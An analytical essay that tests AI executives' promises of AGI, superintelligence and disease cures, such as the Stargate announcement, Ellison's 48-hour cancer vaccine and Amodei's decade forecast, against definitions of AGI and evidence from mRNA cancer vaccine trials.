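# Is there a clear path from current AI to AGI and superintelligence? What has been promised and what has been shown

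## What is being promised, and what would count as delivery

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across roughly the full range of cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all of it. Several large companies say they are working towards one or both. When they raise money and ask governments for help, they cite the benefits they say such systems would bring to medicine, the economy and national security. Critics say the companies rarely explain how any of this would happen.

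Most of the promises appeared together at a White House press conference on January 21, 2025, where President Trump and three executives presented Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) put the planned investment at $500 billion over four years, with the first $100 billion starting immediately. The official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), records what the executives expected from it. Masayoshi Son, who chairs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said AGI was coming "very, very soon", and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems nobody had thought solvable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate". Larry Ellison of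 the software company Oracle described a personal cancer vaccine that robots could make in about 48 hours. Trump promised government help as well, in the form of emergency declarations to help the project get its electricity.

Stargate's data centres train and run large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next fragment. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the fragment that came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, collecting ratings of its replies from people or other models, and having it repeatedly attempt mathematics and programming problems, reinforcing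 whatever led to answers that a computer could check. The finished model can write out long working before it answers. If developers connect it to a browser or a code editor, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. All of this takes computing power. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, traces the present boom to the rule that more data and more computing power bring better performance. That rule connects the hope about heart disease to the plan to build data centres.

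### What would count as AGI

Fortune (2025) pointed out at the time of the announcement that AGI had no agreed definition. It still has none, and the proposed definitions differ enough that AGI looks close under some but not others.

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to apply because it is unclear whether "most" means a share of occupations, hours or wages, and whether the work of nurses and electricians counts. If it does, AGI has to wait for very good robots. Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that definitions of this kind also leave open whether AI is being compared with the best person at a task, a random person or some average of everybody. They compare OpenAI's wording with two other definitions. Google DeepMind's requires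 AI to be at least as capable as humans at most *cognitive* tasks, which removes the need for robots and brings AGI closer. The common view, as Microsoft describes it, requires AI to match human performance at *all* tasks, so one persistent weakness is enough to postpone AGI indefinitely.

For several years AGI also had a financial definition. Under the terms of its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a definition they could use in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 press report that they had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to earn the maximum profit its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder, an AI news site, added that OpenAI was running at a loss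 and expected no annual profit before 2029. By that definition AGI was probably many years off, more or less regardless of what the models could do.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let a panel of independent experts decide whether AGI had been reached. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in OpenAI's words. Willison takes this as the end of the AGI clause. Fletcher and Khan warn more generally that when a contract ties money to AGI, the parties can gain by postponing the declaration or keeping the definition loose.

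Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, adds that Hassabis considers original thought the decisive ingredient and regards the industry's race for scores on fixed test sets as tuning for narrow tasks. He proposes an "Einstein test", in which a system is given everything science knew before 1901 and must derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. (Other accounts of the test put the cut-off at 1911 and ask for general relativity.) This test is far harder to pass than a profit target or an exam, yet Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

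Under a lenient definition, AGI may already be here. Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was a form of AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet uses a stricter definition. He equates intelligence with the efficiency of learning new skills, so a high score may show only that a developer trained the model on large amounts of data. Fletcher and Khan, who review both definitions, conclude that the choice of wording affects what observers measure and which problems a company can put off. "AGI is near" can therefore be true, false or out of date for the same model, and a reader has to ask which definition the speaker is using.

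Delivery is harder to judge for superintelligence than for AGI, because human performance no longer works as a benchmark. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) writes as a long-time supporter of fusion energy, another field with a history of large promises. A fusion plant has to produce more energy than it consumes, and a quantum computer that matters to cryptographers has to break a cipher. Donovan sees no comparable measurement for superintelligence. Son's version shows the difficulty, because nobody can write a test based on problems that mankind never thought it could solve.

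### The argument from unspecified benefits

Critics have built an argument on this looseness. Put in steps, it runs:

1. AI companies ask for capital, electricity and favourable rules now, and justify the request by what AGI will bring.
2. They name the benefits only as ends, such as cured diseases, abundance and security.
3. They describe no mechanism that leads from the system to the benefit, and no measure that would show the promise had failed.
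4. Without a mechanism or a measure, people outside the companies cannot tell whether the work is on course.
5. The public therefore has no ground for believing in the route, and no good reason to pay for it.

This is a mostly fair description of the Stargate announcement. OpenAI wrote that the infrastructure would "generate massive economic benefit for the entire world" but gave no figure. It explained how the benefit would arise only by saying that the project will "enable creative people to figure out how to use AI to elevate humanity". Ellison is the exception, since he at least described a sequence of steps from a blood test to a vaccine.

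Published versions of this criticism differ on what purpose the vagueness serves. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that AGI is a "vague signifier" that lets executives collect billions, some of it public money, without answering for results. Alex Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. They cite California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve the state's traffic and homelessness. They also think promises of AGI helped to motivate the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. Hanna and Bender advise asking which social problems someone promoting AGI wants to paper over.

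That is a sensible question to ask anyone who is selling something, but a speaker's motives don't determine whether the speaker is right. Hanna and Bender also offer a technical reason for doubt: chatbots are programs for predicting words from other words, which is very different from doing science. This describes the first stage of training but leaves out the later ones, in which developers reward a model for solving the problem. We have to test models to find out how capable those later stages can make them, because the phrase "predicting words" doesn't tell us.

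*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves of the Open University of Catalonia, examines why the promises last. Ordinary technology hype ends when the product disappoints and investors leave. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI escapes this cycle because its promises are about an undefined future, which makes them "nearly impossible to verify in the present". Belsunces Gonçalves attributes this to uncertainty about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will earn money. If one application fails, promoters can point to another, and if a date passes, they can name a later one. By contrast, a treatment with one narrow purpose, such as insulin, either works or doesn't, so a failure is hard to explain away.

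This is a good account of how a belief could survive without evidence, but it does not show that the belief is false. People would also keep investing in a vaguely described technology that really was coming. Belsunces Gonçalves writes at one point that AGI is a fiction precisely because it is not technically feasible, but elsewhere describes its feasibility as controversial. The paper's evidence consists of public statements by AGI's promoters, which could not settle the question. Some of those statements also give dates for their predictions, so outsiders can check them.

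The AI Now Institute makes the complaint most relevant to public policy. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other use of the same money. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance of solving it. The institute has long criticised technical fixes for social problems, and it thinks AGI is a worse case than earlier ones because their promoters at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem.

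The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in pursuit of general advances in AI. The institute says the program failed even on its own terms, and presents it as a warning about scaling up computing power and data. Perhaps unintentionally, the example also shows why it is useful to set goals, since people could see that the program had missed its own.

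### The reply from general technologies

Defenders can answer that demanding a list of benefits is a mistake, because nobody can list all the uses of a technology like AI in advance. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, compares AI with steam engines and electricity, and expects that people with easy access to AI and plenty of computing power will "find new ways to generate value". The Stargate announcement expressed the same idea earlier when it referred to "creative people". This is a strong argument. When Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, it sold electric light. Nobody there could have listed the refrigerator, the radio and the hospital scanner, so an investor who insisted on a full list would have missed out on all three.

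But Edison could show a lamp. The first customers for electricity, like the mine owners who bought early steam pumps, paid for one use that they could inspect, and the wider uses grew from there. Because nobody can foresee everything, a speaker can be excused for not describing applications that nobody has thought of yet. That excuse is much weaker for applications the speaker has already picked. Once an executive has named cancer and heart disease, it is fair to ask by what steps the system would help with them.

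It also matters who is asked to accept the uncertainty. Private investors can reasonably back a general technology without knowing what it will be good for, because they chose the risk and can spread it over many investments. Fortune remarked in January 2025 that no one knew how to make money from AI on Stargate's scale, and SoftBank was free to invest anyway. Residents whose government clears the way for a power plant did not choose the risk, so they have a stronger claim to be told specifically what the technology will be good for.

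### Capability and impact

Both the argument and the reply tend to conflate two questions: whether AI systems are on course to match people across the full range of cognitive work (*capability*), and whether such systems would bring the promised benefit (*impact*). Son covered both in a few sentences, going directly from AGI's arrival to the solution of mankind's problems.

Capability and impact require different kinds of evidence. Researchers test capability by giving systems tasks. To show impact, somebody has to measure a change in a real outcome, such as survival or economic output, and attribute it to AI by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. In another of his examples at the White House, Ellison said AI would let a doctor on a reservation see how a specialist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, would treat the same patient. Even if the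 system does this perfectly, the doctor still has to read the advice and trust it, the clinic has to obtain the drug, and the patient has to be able to travel for the surgery. Whether patients live longer depends on all of these steps, and testing the model only checks the advice.

A vague promise does not show that there is no route to AGI. Altman's failure to explain how AI will cure heart disease is weak evidence of what the next model will be able to do. A very capable model, in turn, does not show that the promised benefits will follow. The AI Now Institute argues that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, mostly pose clear, closed-ended questions and are poor proxies for curing cancer or dealing with climate change. Better benchmarks would help measure capability, but it would still take clinical trials to show that a treatment works. Benefits can also arrive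 without AGI. Donovan notes that specialised tools have already brought significant advances in fields from science to photography. Even an excellent new drug from an AI laboratory would therefore not by itself confirm that general intelligence was close.

Some definitions of AGI, such as a system that earns $100 billion or one that outperforms people at most paid work, imply a large economic effect. These definitions make it easy to assume that everybody else would benefit too, but a company can make $100 billion without curing anyone.

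### Four tests of a promise

A promise that people can hold someone to, called a specified claim here, has four parts. It states the *outcome*, or what will be different in the world; a *measure* that lets people who disagree about AI agree on whether the outcome happened; a *date*; and the *mechanism* by which AI would bring the outcome about. Anyone deciding whether to pay needs the mechanism, because until the date arrives they can only check whether its early steps are working. Forecasters can do without it, since they only need to know whether the outcome happened.

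Altman's sentence about disease and OpenAI's sentence about spending come from the same day and the same project:

| Test | Diseases "cured at an unprecedented rate" | $500 billion for AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cures for various cancers and for heart disease | New data centres for OpenAI in the United States |
| Measure | None: no current rate to compare with, and no definition of a cure | Dollars invested |
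| Date | None beyond "as this technology progresses" | Four years, so January 2029 |
| Mechanism | None | The project's funders supply the money and its technology partners help to build |

The spending claim passes, but it is a promise about building AI, so its mechanism is finance and construction. The disease claim gives a rough outcome and fails on everything else. Altman was answering a question from the President at a press conference, and few people would produce a detailed research plan on the spot. But the announcement, which was written in advance, is just as vague about benefits, though it is exact about money.

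The medical promise could be made specific in a few more words. For example, someone could promise that by 2035 the death rate from pancreatic cancer in the United States will be half what it was in 2024, because AI-read blood tests will find most tumours while surgeons can still remove them. That may well be wrong, but people could find out before 2035. If the tests were still missing early tumours in 2030, the promise would probably fail. Even if the death rate did halve, the cause might be better drugs or less smoking rather than AI. The most reliable way to find out would be a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the new test or ordinary care and then counts the deaths in each group.

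## The 48-hour cancer vaccine announced with Stargate

Larry Ellison made the most detailed medical promise at the Stargate press conference, after Altman had answered generally about curing diseases. In the transcript of Trump's remarks, Ellison calls a cancer vaccine "one of the most exciting things we're working on", using tools from OpenAI and SoftBank. He explained that small fragments of a tumour float in the patient's blood, so AI could use a blood test to find the cancer early and tell whether it was a serious threat. A laboratory would then sequence the tumour's genes so that a vaccine could be designed against that person's cancer. Ellison said robots, also with the help of AI, could make the vaccine "in about 48 hours".

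Ellison finished by asking the audience to imagine early detection and a vaccine "for your particular cancer aimed at you", "available in 48 hours". The 48 hours could mean the time it takes to manufacture the vaccine or the patient's whole wait. Dunne, in *Behemoth AI project 'Stargate' to revolutionize cancer treatment, Ellison claims*, took it the second way and told readers that AI would examine a blood sample and develop a shot within two days. The difference matters because only the first reading is fairly plausible.

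Ellison does better than Altman on the four tests but still falls short. The outcome he described is clear enough, that people with cancer would get a vaccine made for them. His measure is easy to check but covers only speed, so a vaccine that arrived in 48 hours and did nothing would pass. He gave no date. He listed the main stages of the mechanism but left out choosing which mutations to attack, which is where software matters most. He named no drug company, hospital or trial. The companies behind the main trials of such vaccines are Moderna and Merck, and BioNTech and Genentech, rather than Oracle, OpenAI or SoftBank.

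A more specific promise already existed in Britain. Scientific American's *Personalized mRNA vaccines will revolutionize cancer treatment* describes a BioNTech and National Health Service programme that aims to provide personalised vaccines to up to 10,000 patients by 2030, although the words "up to" make that number easy to meet.

### From tumour to vaccine

A personalised cancer vaccine treats people who already have cancer. Tumours grow from the patient's own cells, so the immune system often fails to recognise them as a threat. But a tumour's mutations produce neoantigens, protein fragments that healthy cells lack. The vaccine carries instructions for building these neoantigens, in the form of messenger RNA (mRNA) packed into tiny particles of fat. The patient's cells build the neoantigens, and immune cells called T cells learn to attack cells that carry them. Doctors usually give the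 vaccine after surgery, to kill cancer cells that the surgeon missed. They combine it with a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that prevents tumours from switching T cells off.

Barbara Brigham was one of the first people to receive such a vaccine for pancreatic cancer. Surgeons at Memorial Sloan Kettering removed her tumour in the fall of 2020, when she was 74. Laboratory staff froze one piece of tissue, preserved others in formalin and wax, and cut slices for the microscope. More than 50 people had helped by the time a pathologist looked at the tumour the next day, according to Scientific American. Brigham got her first dose about two months later.

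In between, a laboratory has to read the DNA of the tumour and of healthy tissue and compare them to find the mutations. It then faces the difficult task of choosing which mutations to target. A tumour can have as many as 10,000 distinct proteins on the surface of its cells, while Moderna's vaccine has room for at most 34 neoantigens. T cells can detect a protein fragment only if the cell displays it on its surface, bound to a carrier molecule known as MHC. These carriers differ from person to person, so the same mutation may be detectable in one patient but not in another.

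Laboratories use prediction software for this, typically neural networks that developers train on measurements of which fragments attach to which carriers. For a new patient, the program scores each mutated fragment, and the laboratory builds the vaccine from the best candidates. This software is a small, specialised kind of AI that has little in common with a chatbot.

The software can choose the wrong fragments. Some never reach the cell's surface. Others closely resemble a healthy protein, so the immune system ignores them or attacks healthy tissue. The tumour also keeps changing after the surgeon takes the sample. When Vinod Balachandran's group at Memorial Sloan Kettering studied people who had survived pancreatic cancer for years, it found that their most abundant tumour-fighting cells targeted one-off mutations rather than KRAS, the obvious target because its mutation usually drives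 the disease. The group could discover this only because the hospital had kept tissue samples for more than a decade. A more capable model might have generated the idea, but researchers would still have needed the samples to check it.

Once the laboratory has its list, designing the mRNA is quick, because most of the molecule is the same for every patient and only the middle section changes. Manufacturing is harder. Moderna learned to make COVID-19 vaccine in batches of thousands of litres, but a personal vaccine needs a few millilitres, with a new recipe each time. The company is working with a robotics firm that prepares sterile kits of raw materials, so Ellison was right that robots have a part in making these vaccines.

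Each batch then has to pass quality control. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went through 40 tests, and one of them, for contamination with living organisms, used to take two weeks. The traditional version of this test is slow because staff put a sample into nutrient broth and wait to see whether anything grows. Scott Nickerson, who oversees manufacturing of personalised therapies at Moderna, told Scientific American that the company had cut the contamination test to eight days and hopes to reach five, with all the other tests finished in the same period.

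The table puts the steps together. The times for sequencing, computing and manufacture are rough figures for current equipment.

| Step | Time now | What AI already does | Would a more capable model shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking and preparing the tumour | About a day after surgery | Little | Hardly: the work is mostly handling and chemistry |
| Sequencing | One to three days | Helps to tell mutations from reading errors | Hardly: faster machines would |
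| Choosing neoantigens | Hours of computing, plus checks | Ranks the candidates | Only by hours, but it might choose better |
| Designing the mRNA | Hours | Helps to write the sequence | Only by hours |
| Manufacture | Several days | Helps to run automated equipment | Somewhat, through better equipment and scheduling |
| Quality release | Eight days for the sterility test | Organises the dozens of tests | Perhaps, by helping people invent faster tests |
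| Dosing | About 24 weeks for nine doses | Nothing | No |

If Ellison's robots made the vaccine in two days, the patient would still wait 13 days, even with no delays between steps: one day to prepare the tumour, two for sequencing and choosing the targets, two for manufacture and eight for quality control. If Moderna met its five-day goal for quality control, the wait would be ten days. Ellison's 48 hours could cover manufacture, or perhaps sequencing and choosing the targets, but not the whole process, since quality control alone takes four times as long.

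Two days is also only about 3% of the two months that Brigham waited. At its old speed, the sterility test would have taken two weeks of that time, and queues, transport and scarce production slots probably account for much of the rest. Hospitals and manufacturers can reduce such delays without AGI by adding equipment and improving scheduling.

A highly capable AI might find ways around some of these limits, for instance by designing a sterility test that detects a few bacteria directly instead of waiting for them to multiply. That would help, but somebody would have to build the test, show that it misses nothing the old one catches, and convince regulators, so it would start saving time only years after the AI proposed it.

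### The melanoma trials

The strongest evidence that personalised vaccines work comes from melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer. Melanomas have many mutations, which gives the immune system plenty to recognise. Moderna and Merck have tested their vaccine, intismeran autogene, in two randomised trials of patients whose melanoma had been completely removed by surgery but who had a high risk of it coming back. All the patients received Merck's checkpoint inhibitor pembrolizumab (Keytruda), and two thirds also received the vaccine.

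epocrates, a reference service for doctors, describes the smaller trial, which enrolled patients in Australia and the United States from 2019 to 2021. It was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who was getting the vaccine. In the larger trial neither did, because the comparison group received placebo injections, as OncLive's *Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Meets RFS and DMFS End Points* (2026) explains. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, gives the detailed results of that trial, and Clinical Research News' *Moderna and Merck Report Five-Year Melanoma Data Showing Durable Benefit* (2026) gives the latest ones for the smaller trial.

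| | Phase 2b trial (KEYNOTE-942) | Phase 3 trial (INTerpath-001) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 157 | 1,137 |
| Stage of melanoma | IIIB to IV | IIB to IV |
| Median follow-up | 60.3 months | 24.6 months |
| Reduction in risk of recurrence or death | 49% | 42% |
| Reduction in risk of distant spread or death | 59% | 38% |
| Overall survival | A favourable trend, not a confirmed benefit | Too early to tell |

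These percentages come from hazard ratios, which compare how fast something happens in two groups. In the phase 3 trial, the hazard ratio for recurrence or death was 0.58, so at any given time these events were happening 42% less often among patients who got the vaccine. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.45 to 0.75, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the others, a difference of about one patient in eight.

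The vaccine made no visible difference in the first six months, when the hazard ratio was 0.99. After that it was 0.42. MarketWatch's *Moderna's cancer vaccine is 'likely' to get approved* (2026) quotes Jane Healy, who heads early cancer trials at Merck, as saying that the immune system needs time to learn its targets. This fits how the vaccine works and its dosing schedule, since nine injections three weeks apart take 24 weeks. Looking only at the later period can mislead, because it compares the patients who got that far rather than everyone who was randomly assigned. But the two groups had fared about equally until then, and the researchers had planned the analysis in advance, so this probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

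If protection takes about half a year to appear, a 48-hour vaccine that let treatment start several weeks earlier would help patients whose cancer returns soon after surgery, but it might change little for most others. There is a hint in the results that speed matters for some patients. When the researchers left out participants who never received a dose of vaccine or placebo as planned, the hazard ratio improved from 0.58 to 0.51. Patients can miss treatment for many reasons, but if some relapsed while waiting, faster production would have given them a chance to be treated.

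The vaccine added few serious side effects, though about half of the vaccinated patients had a fever. Severe reactions to the treatment occurred in 14.2% of vaccinated patients and 13.4% of unvaccinated patients.

All this is good evidence that the approach works in melanoma. Dunne quotes Vinay Prasad, a physician at the University of California San Francisco, who responded to Ellison in January 2025 by predicting that "mRNA cancer vaccines are going to fail". Prasad was wrong, at least about melanoma. But the trials haven't yet shown that vaccinated patients live longer. Moderna's share price fell sharply on the day of the results, partly because investors had hoped for an effect as large as the one in the smaller trial.

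Some analysts doubt that doctors will need the vaccine. Giving a checkpoint inhibitor *before* surgery also reduces recurrence, and it may cost much less. Daniel Olson, an oncologist at the University of Chicago who works at a site for other trials of the vaccine, told MarketWatch that the comparison is misleading. The studies of treatment before surgery enrolled people whose doctors could already see that the melanoma had reached stage III. Patients in the vaccine trial learned their stage only after the operation, too late for the earlier treatment. That answers the objection for those patients, but the vaccine might still add little for people who could have been treated before surgery. A trial comparing the two treatments directly would show whether it does.

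Regulators have not yet approved the vaccine. The National's *Skin cancer breakthrough delivers second act for Moderna's mRNA vaccines* (2026) reports that Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, thinks approval could come as soon as 2027. Moderna and Merck are running nine phase 2 and 3 trials in several cancers, including three phase 3 trials in lung cancer.

### BioNTech's vaccine for pancreatic cancer

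BioNTech's personalised vaccine, autogene cevumeran, has had its most striking result in pancreatic cancer, which seemed a poor candidate. Pancreatic tumours have few mutations, so researchers had assumed the immune system would find little to attack. Balachandran argued that having fewer mutations could even be an advantage, because there are fewer wrong targets to choose from.

Brigham was one of 16 patients who received the vaccine in a phase 1 trial, which mainly tests safety. Eight of them developed a strong immune response. Scientific American reports that six of those eight were still in remission years later, compared with one of the eight who responded weakly or not at all. In Brigham's blood, T cells against the tumour started at around one in 500,000. After four doses, the most common type made up between one in 20 and one in 50 of all her T cells, and it was still in that range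 three years later.

The blood measurements show that the vaccine can train the immune system against a pancreatic tumour, but not that it kept the cancer away. The trial had no comparison group, and patients who respond strongly to a vaccine may have healthier immune systems, which could also be better at controlling cancer without help. The results can't be fairly compared with the 8% five-year survival rate for the most common form of pancreatic cancer, because that figure includes many people whose cancer had already spread too far for surgery, while everyone in the trial had had their tumour removed. A larger phase 2 trial is under way.

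### How much of the benefit comes from AI

The phase 3 melanoma trial showed that the vaccine as a whole has an effect, but not how much of that effect comes from AI, because no group received a vaccine whose targets researchers had picked in some other way. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to a vaccine designed with the best available model or to one designed with a simpler rule, such as picking the mutations that the tumour's cells express most strongly, and then compare recurrences between the groups.

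Prediction software probably matters, since choosing 34 targets by hand from a long list of mutations would be slow and unreliable, but the vaccine also depended on other advances. Alongside AI, Scientific American credits discoveries about the immune system, experience from making COVID-19 vaccines and the falling cost of sequencing. In his account of the phase 3 result in *IR Insights*, Bancel (2026) thanks the company's research, manufacturing, digital and other teams and doesn't mention AI. Companies usually publicize their use of AI, so the omission is mildly informative, although a short message to investors can leave out a lot.

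The smaller melanoma trial finished enrolling patients in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the larger trial, half the patients had been under observation for more than two years when the results appeared in October 2026, so they must have joined before the Stargate press conference. Any AI that contributed to these vaccines wasn't a large language model running in a Stargate data centre, and their medical benefit arrived without AGI.

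Larger models could still improve the next generation of vaccines. Half of the patients in the pancreatic trial had no strong immune response, and better predictions might have helped some of them. Developers would need more data to train such a model, particularly records of which neoantigens set off a response in patients and which did not. Those records come from trials, which take years.

### Rosie the dog

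In March 2026, news that a Sydney man had used ChatGPT to get a cancer vaccine for his dog seemed to many people to confirm what Ellison had described. *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke* (Ma, 2026) reports that the man, Paul Conyngham, learned in 2024 that his dog Rosie had cancer, and that neither chemotherapy nor surgery got rid of the tumours. ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and pointed him to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales, which sequenced Rosie's DNA for a fee. He worked out a plan with ChatGPT and used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts protein shapes, to look for mutated proteins that a treatment could target.

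Conyngham first found an existing drug that looked suitable, but its manufacturer refused to supply it. Then Pall Thordarson, who directs the university's RNA Institute, used Conyngham's data to develop an mRNA vaccine in less than two months. Rosie had her first injection in December 2025 and a booster in February. Most of her tumours shrank dramatically, though some didn't respond, and she had the energy to chase rabbits again. Conyngham says he does not believe it is a cure.

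This is weak evidence that the vaccine works. Rosie is one animal, and nobody can know how her tumours would have developed without the vaccine. Journalists also had a reason to write about her because she got better, and they would probably never have heard of a dog that had the same treatment and died.

The case is more interesting as evidence about access to expertise. Conyngham had no medical training, and a chatbot helped him learn which treatments existed, what data he needed and which laboratory could produce it. A few years earlier he would have needed a well-connected scientist, and many owners would have given up. AI gave him much of the knowledge, but he was also an engineer with data science experience, he could pay for sequencing, and he persuaded a leading RNA laboratory to make the vaccine. The vaccine still took nearly as long as Brigham's had five years earlier.

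### Money for mRNA research

The administration that promoted Stargate partly on the promise of an mRNA vaccine also cut research on such vaccines. In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, cancelled nearly $500 million of funding for mRNA vaccines against viruses such as influenza. According to BioSpace, a trade news site, the cuts covered more than 20 contracts, including some with Moderna, which stopped work on three vaccine candidates that November. The cancelled funding was about a thousandth of Stargate's planned budget, though it came from taxpayers and Stargate's money comes from investors.

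None of that money was for cancer vaccines, and Moderna and Merck's trials went ahead. But cancer and virus vaccines share most of their technology, so cuts to one tend to slow the other. BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine came from decades of work on cancer, and the factories and safety record from the pandemic have since helped cancer vaccines.

Cancer research also lost money directly. Funding from the National Cancer Institute fell by 31% in the first three months of 2025, according to a Senate analysis cited by Scientific American. The National Institutes of Health also announced plans to cap its payments for research grant overheads at 15%, down from the usual 50 to 60%. Miriam Merad, a cancer immunologist at Mount Sinai in New York, said her department had hired fewer young researchers within months. Companies can pay for late trials of a vaccine that already looks promising, but they rely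 on this kind of public research to find the next one. Lennard Lee, who advises the National Health Service on cancer vaccine trials, thinks that Britain is well placed to continue the work but that the field also needs more trials in the United States, which has many more cancer research centres.

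## The promise to end cancer and other major diseases within a decade

Ellison promised a new kind of treatment, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised the end of whole diseases several times since 2024. He first made the promise in a long essay that gives reasons and some numbers, so outsiders can examine it much more closely than anything the executives said at the Stargate launch.

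### From the essay to the investor video

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, describes what might follow "powerful AI", his term for something close to AGI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guessed that with such a system, biology could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

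In August 2026 Amodei wrote in a post, which Willison quotes at length, that the line about AI curing cancer had become a cliché and that most people thought it deceptive. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He wrote that the way to win back trust was to actually cure cancer.

Amodei was admitting a failure to deliver, but he did not withdraw the forecast. The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported that by the end of the month he was predicting AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. In September, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he added that the goal was possible if people could apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

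The condition was gone by November 10, when Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors ahead of a stock market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei saying in the company's video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Anthropic's founders were more careful in a letter to the same investors, writing that AI would greatly speed up medicine, "potentially curing" such diseases.

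| | Essay, October 2024 | Video, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more; some rare cancers remain | A relic of the past |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention; existing damage may be hard to reverse | A relic of the past |
| Heart disease | Better treatment | A relic of the past |
| Mental illness | Most of it probably curable | A relic of the past |
| Date | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Before November 2036 |

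The date has hardly moved, since the essay's window would run from 2031 to 2036 if powerful AI had arrived in 2026. But a later arrival would push back the essay's window, whereas the video's ten years have already started. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes the same change, and the loss of the separate goals for each disease. The essay did fairly well on the four tests of a promise, at least for cancer. The video has a firmer date but no measure of success. A "relic" could be a disease that nobody catches any more, like smallpox, or one that rarely kills, as heart disease could become while millions of people still took pills for it. "Cure" is just as unclear, and The Argument points out that it could mean that people who have had cancer are as likely as everyone else to survive the next five years.

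Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made a similar promise with a less definite date. Topol (2026) quotes him as saying that the end of disease is within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". Altman's promise is even more tentative. Transformer quotes him as writing that "maybe with 10GW of compute", meaning data centres that draw ten gigawatts of power, AI can work out how to cure cancer.

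Amodei's 95% is the only one of these targets precise enough to check against a trend. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and concludes that medicine is on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take 148 years. So if AI compressed a century of this trend into a decade, it would still miss the target. To reach it in ten years, the death rate would have to fall by 26% every year. Amodei also expects new discoveries that would break the trend, and they might, but in that case the trend itself gives little support for the 95% target.

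### Amodei's case for intelligence

Amodei writes in his essay that slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things, and people's laws and habits would hold back even a country's worth of geniuses. He says that developing a cancer cure may take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can reduce, and he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year.

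He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples are mostly tools, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them, and because many came from small projects that nobody expected much of. Scientists had also known about the natural CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If he is right about the shortage, millions of very skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. They could work on many of them at the same time, because many don't depend on each other.

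This is also Amodei's answer to people who say that AI can only analyse the data it gets. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, direct robots or people to carry them out, and invent new ways of measuring. He thinks researchers have failed to solve Alzheimer's largely because they can't isolate what causes it, so better measurement could lead to fairly simple ways of preventing it.

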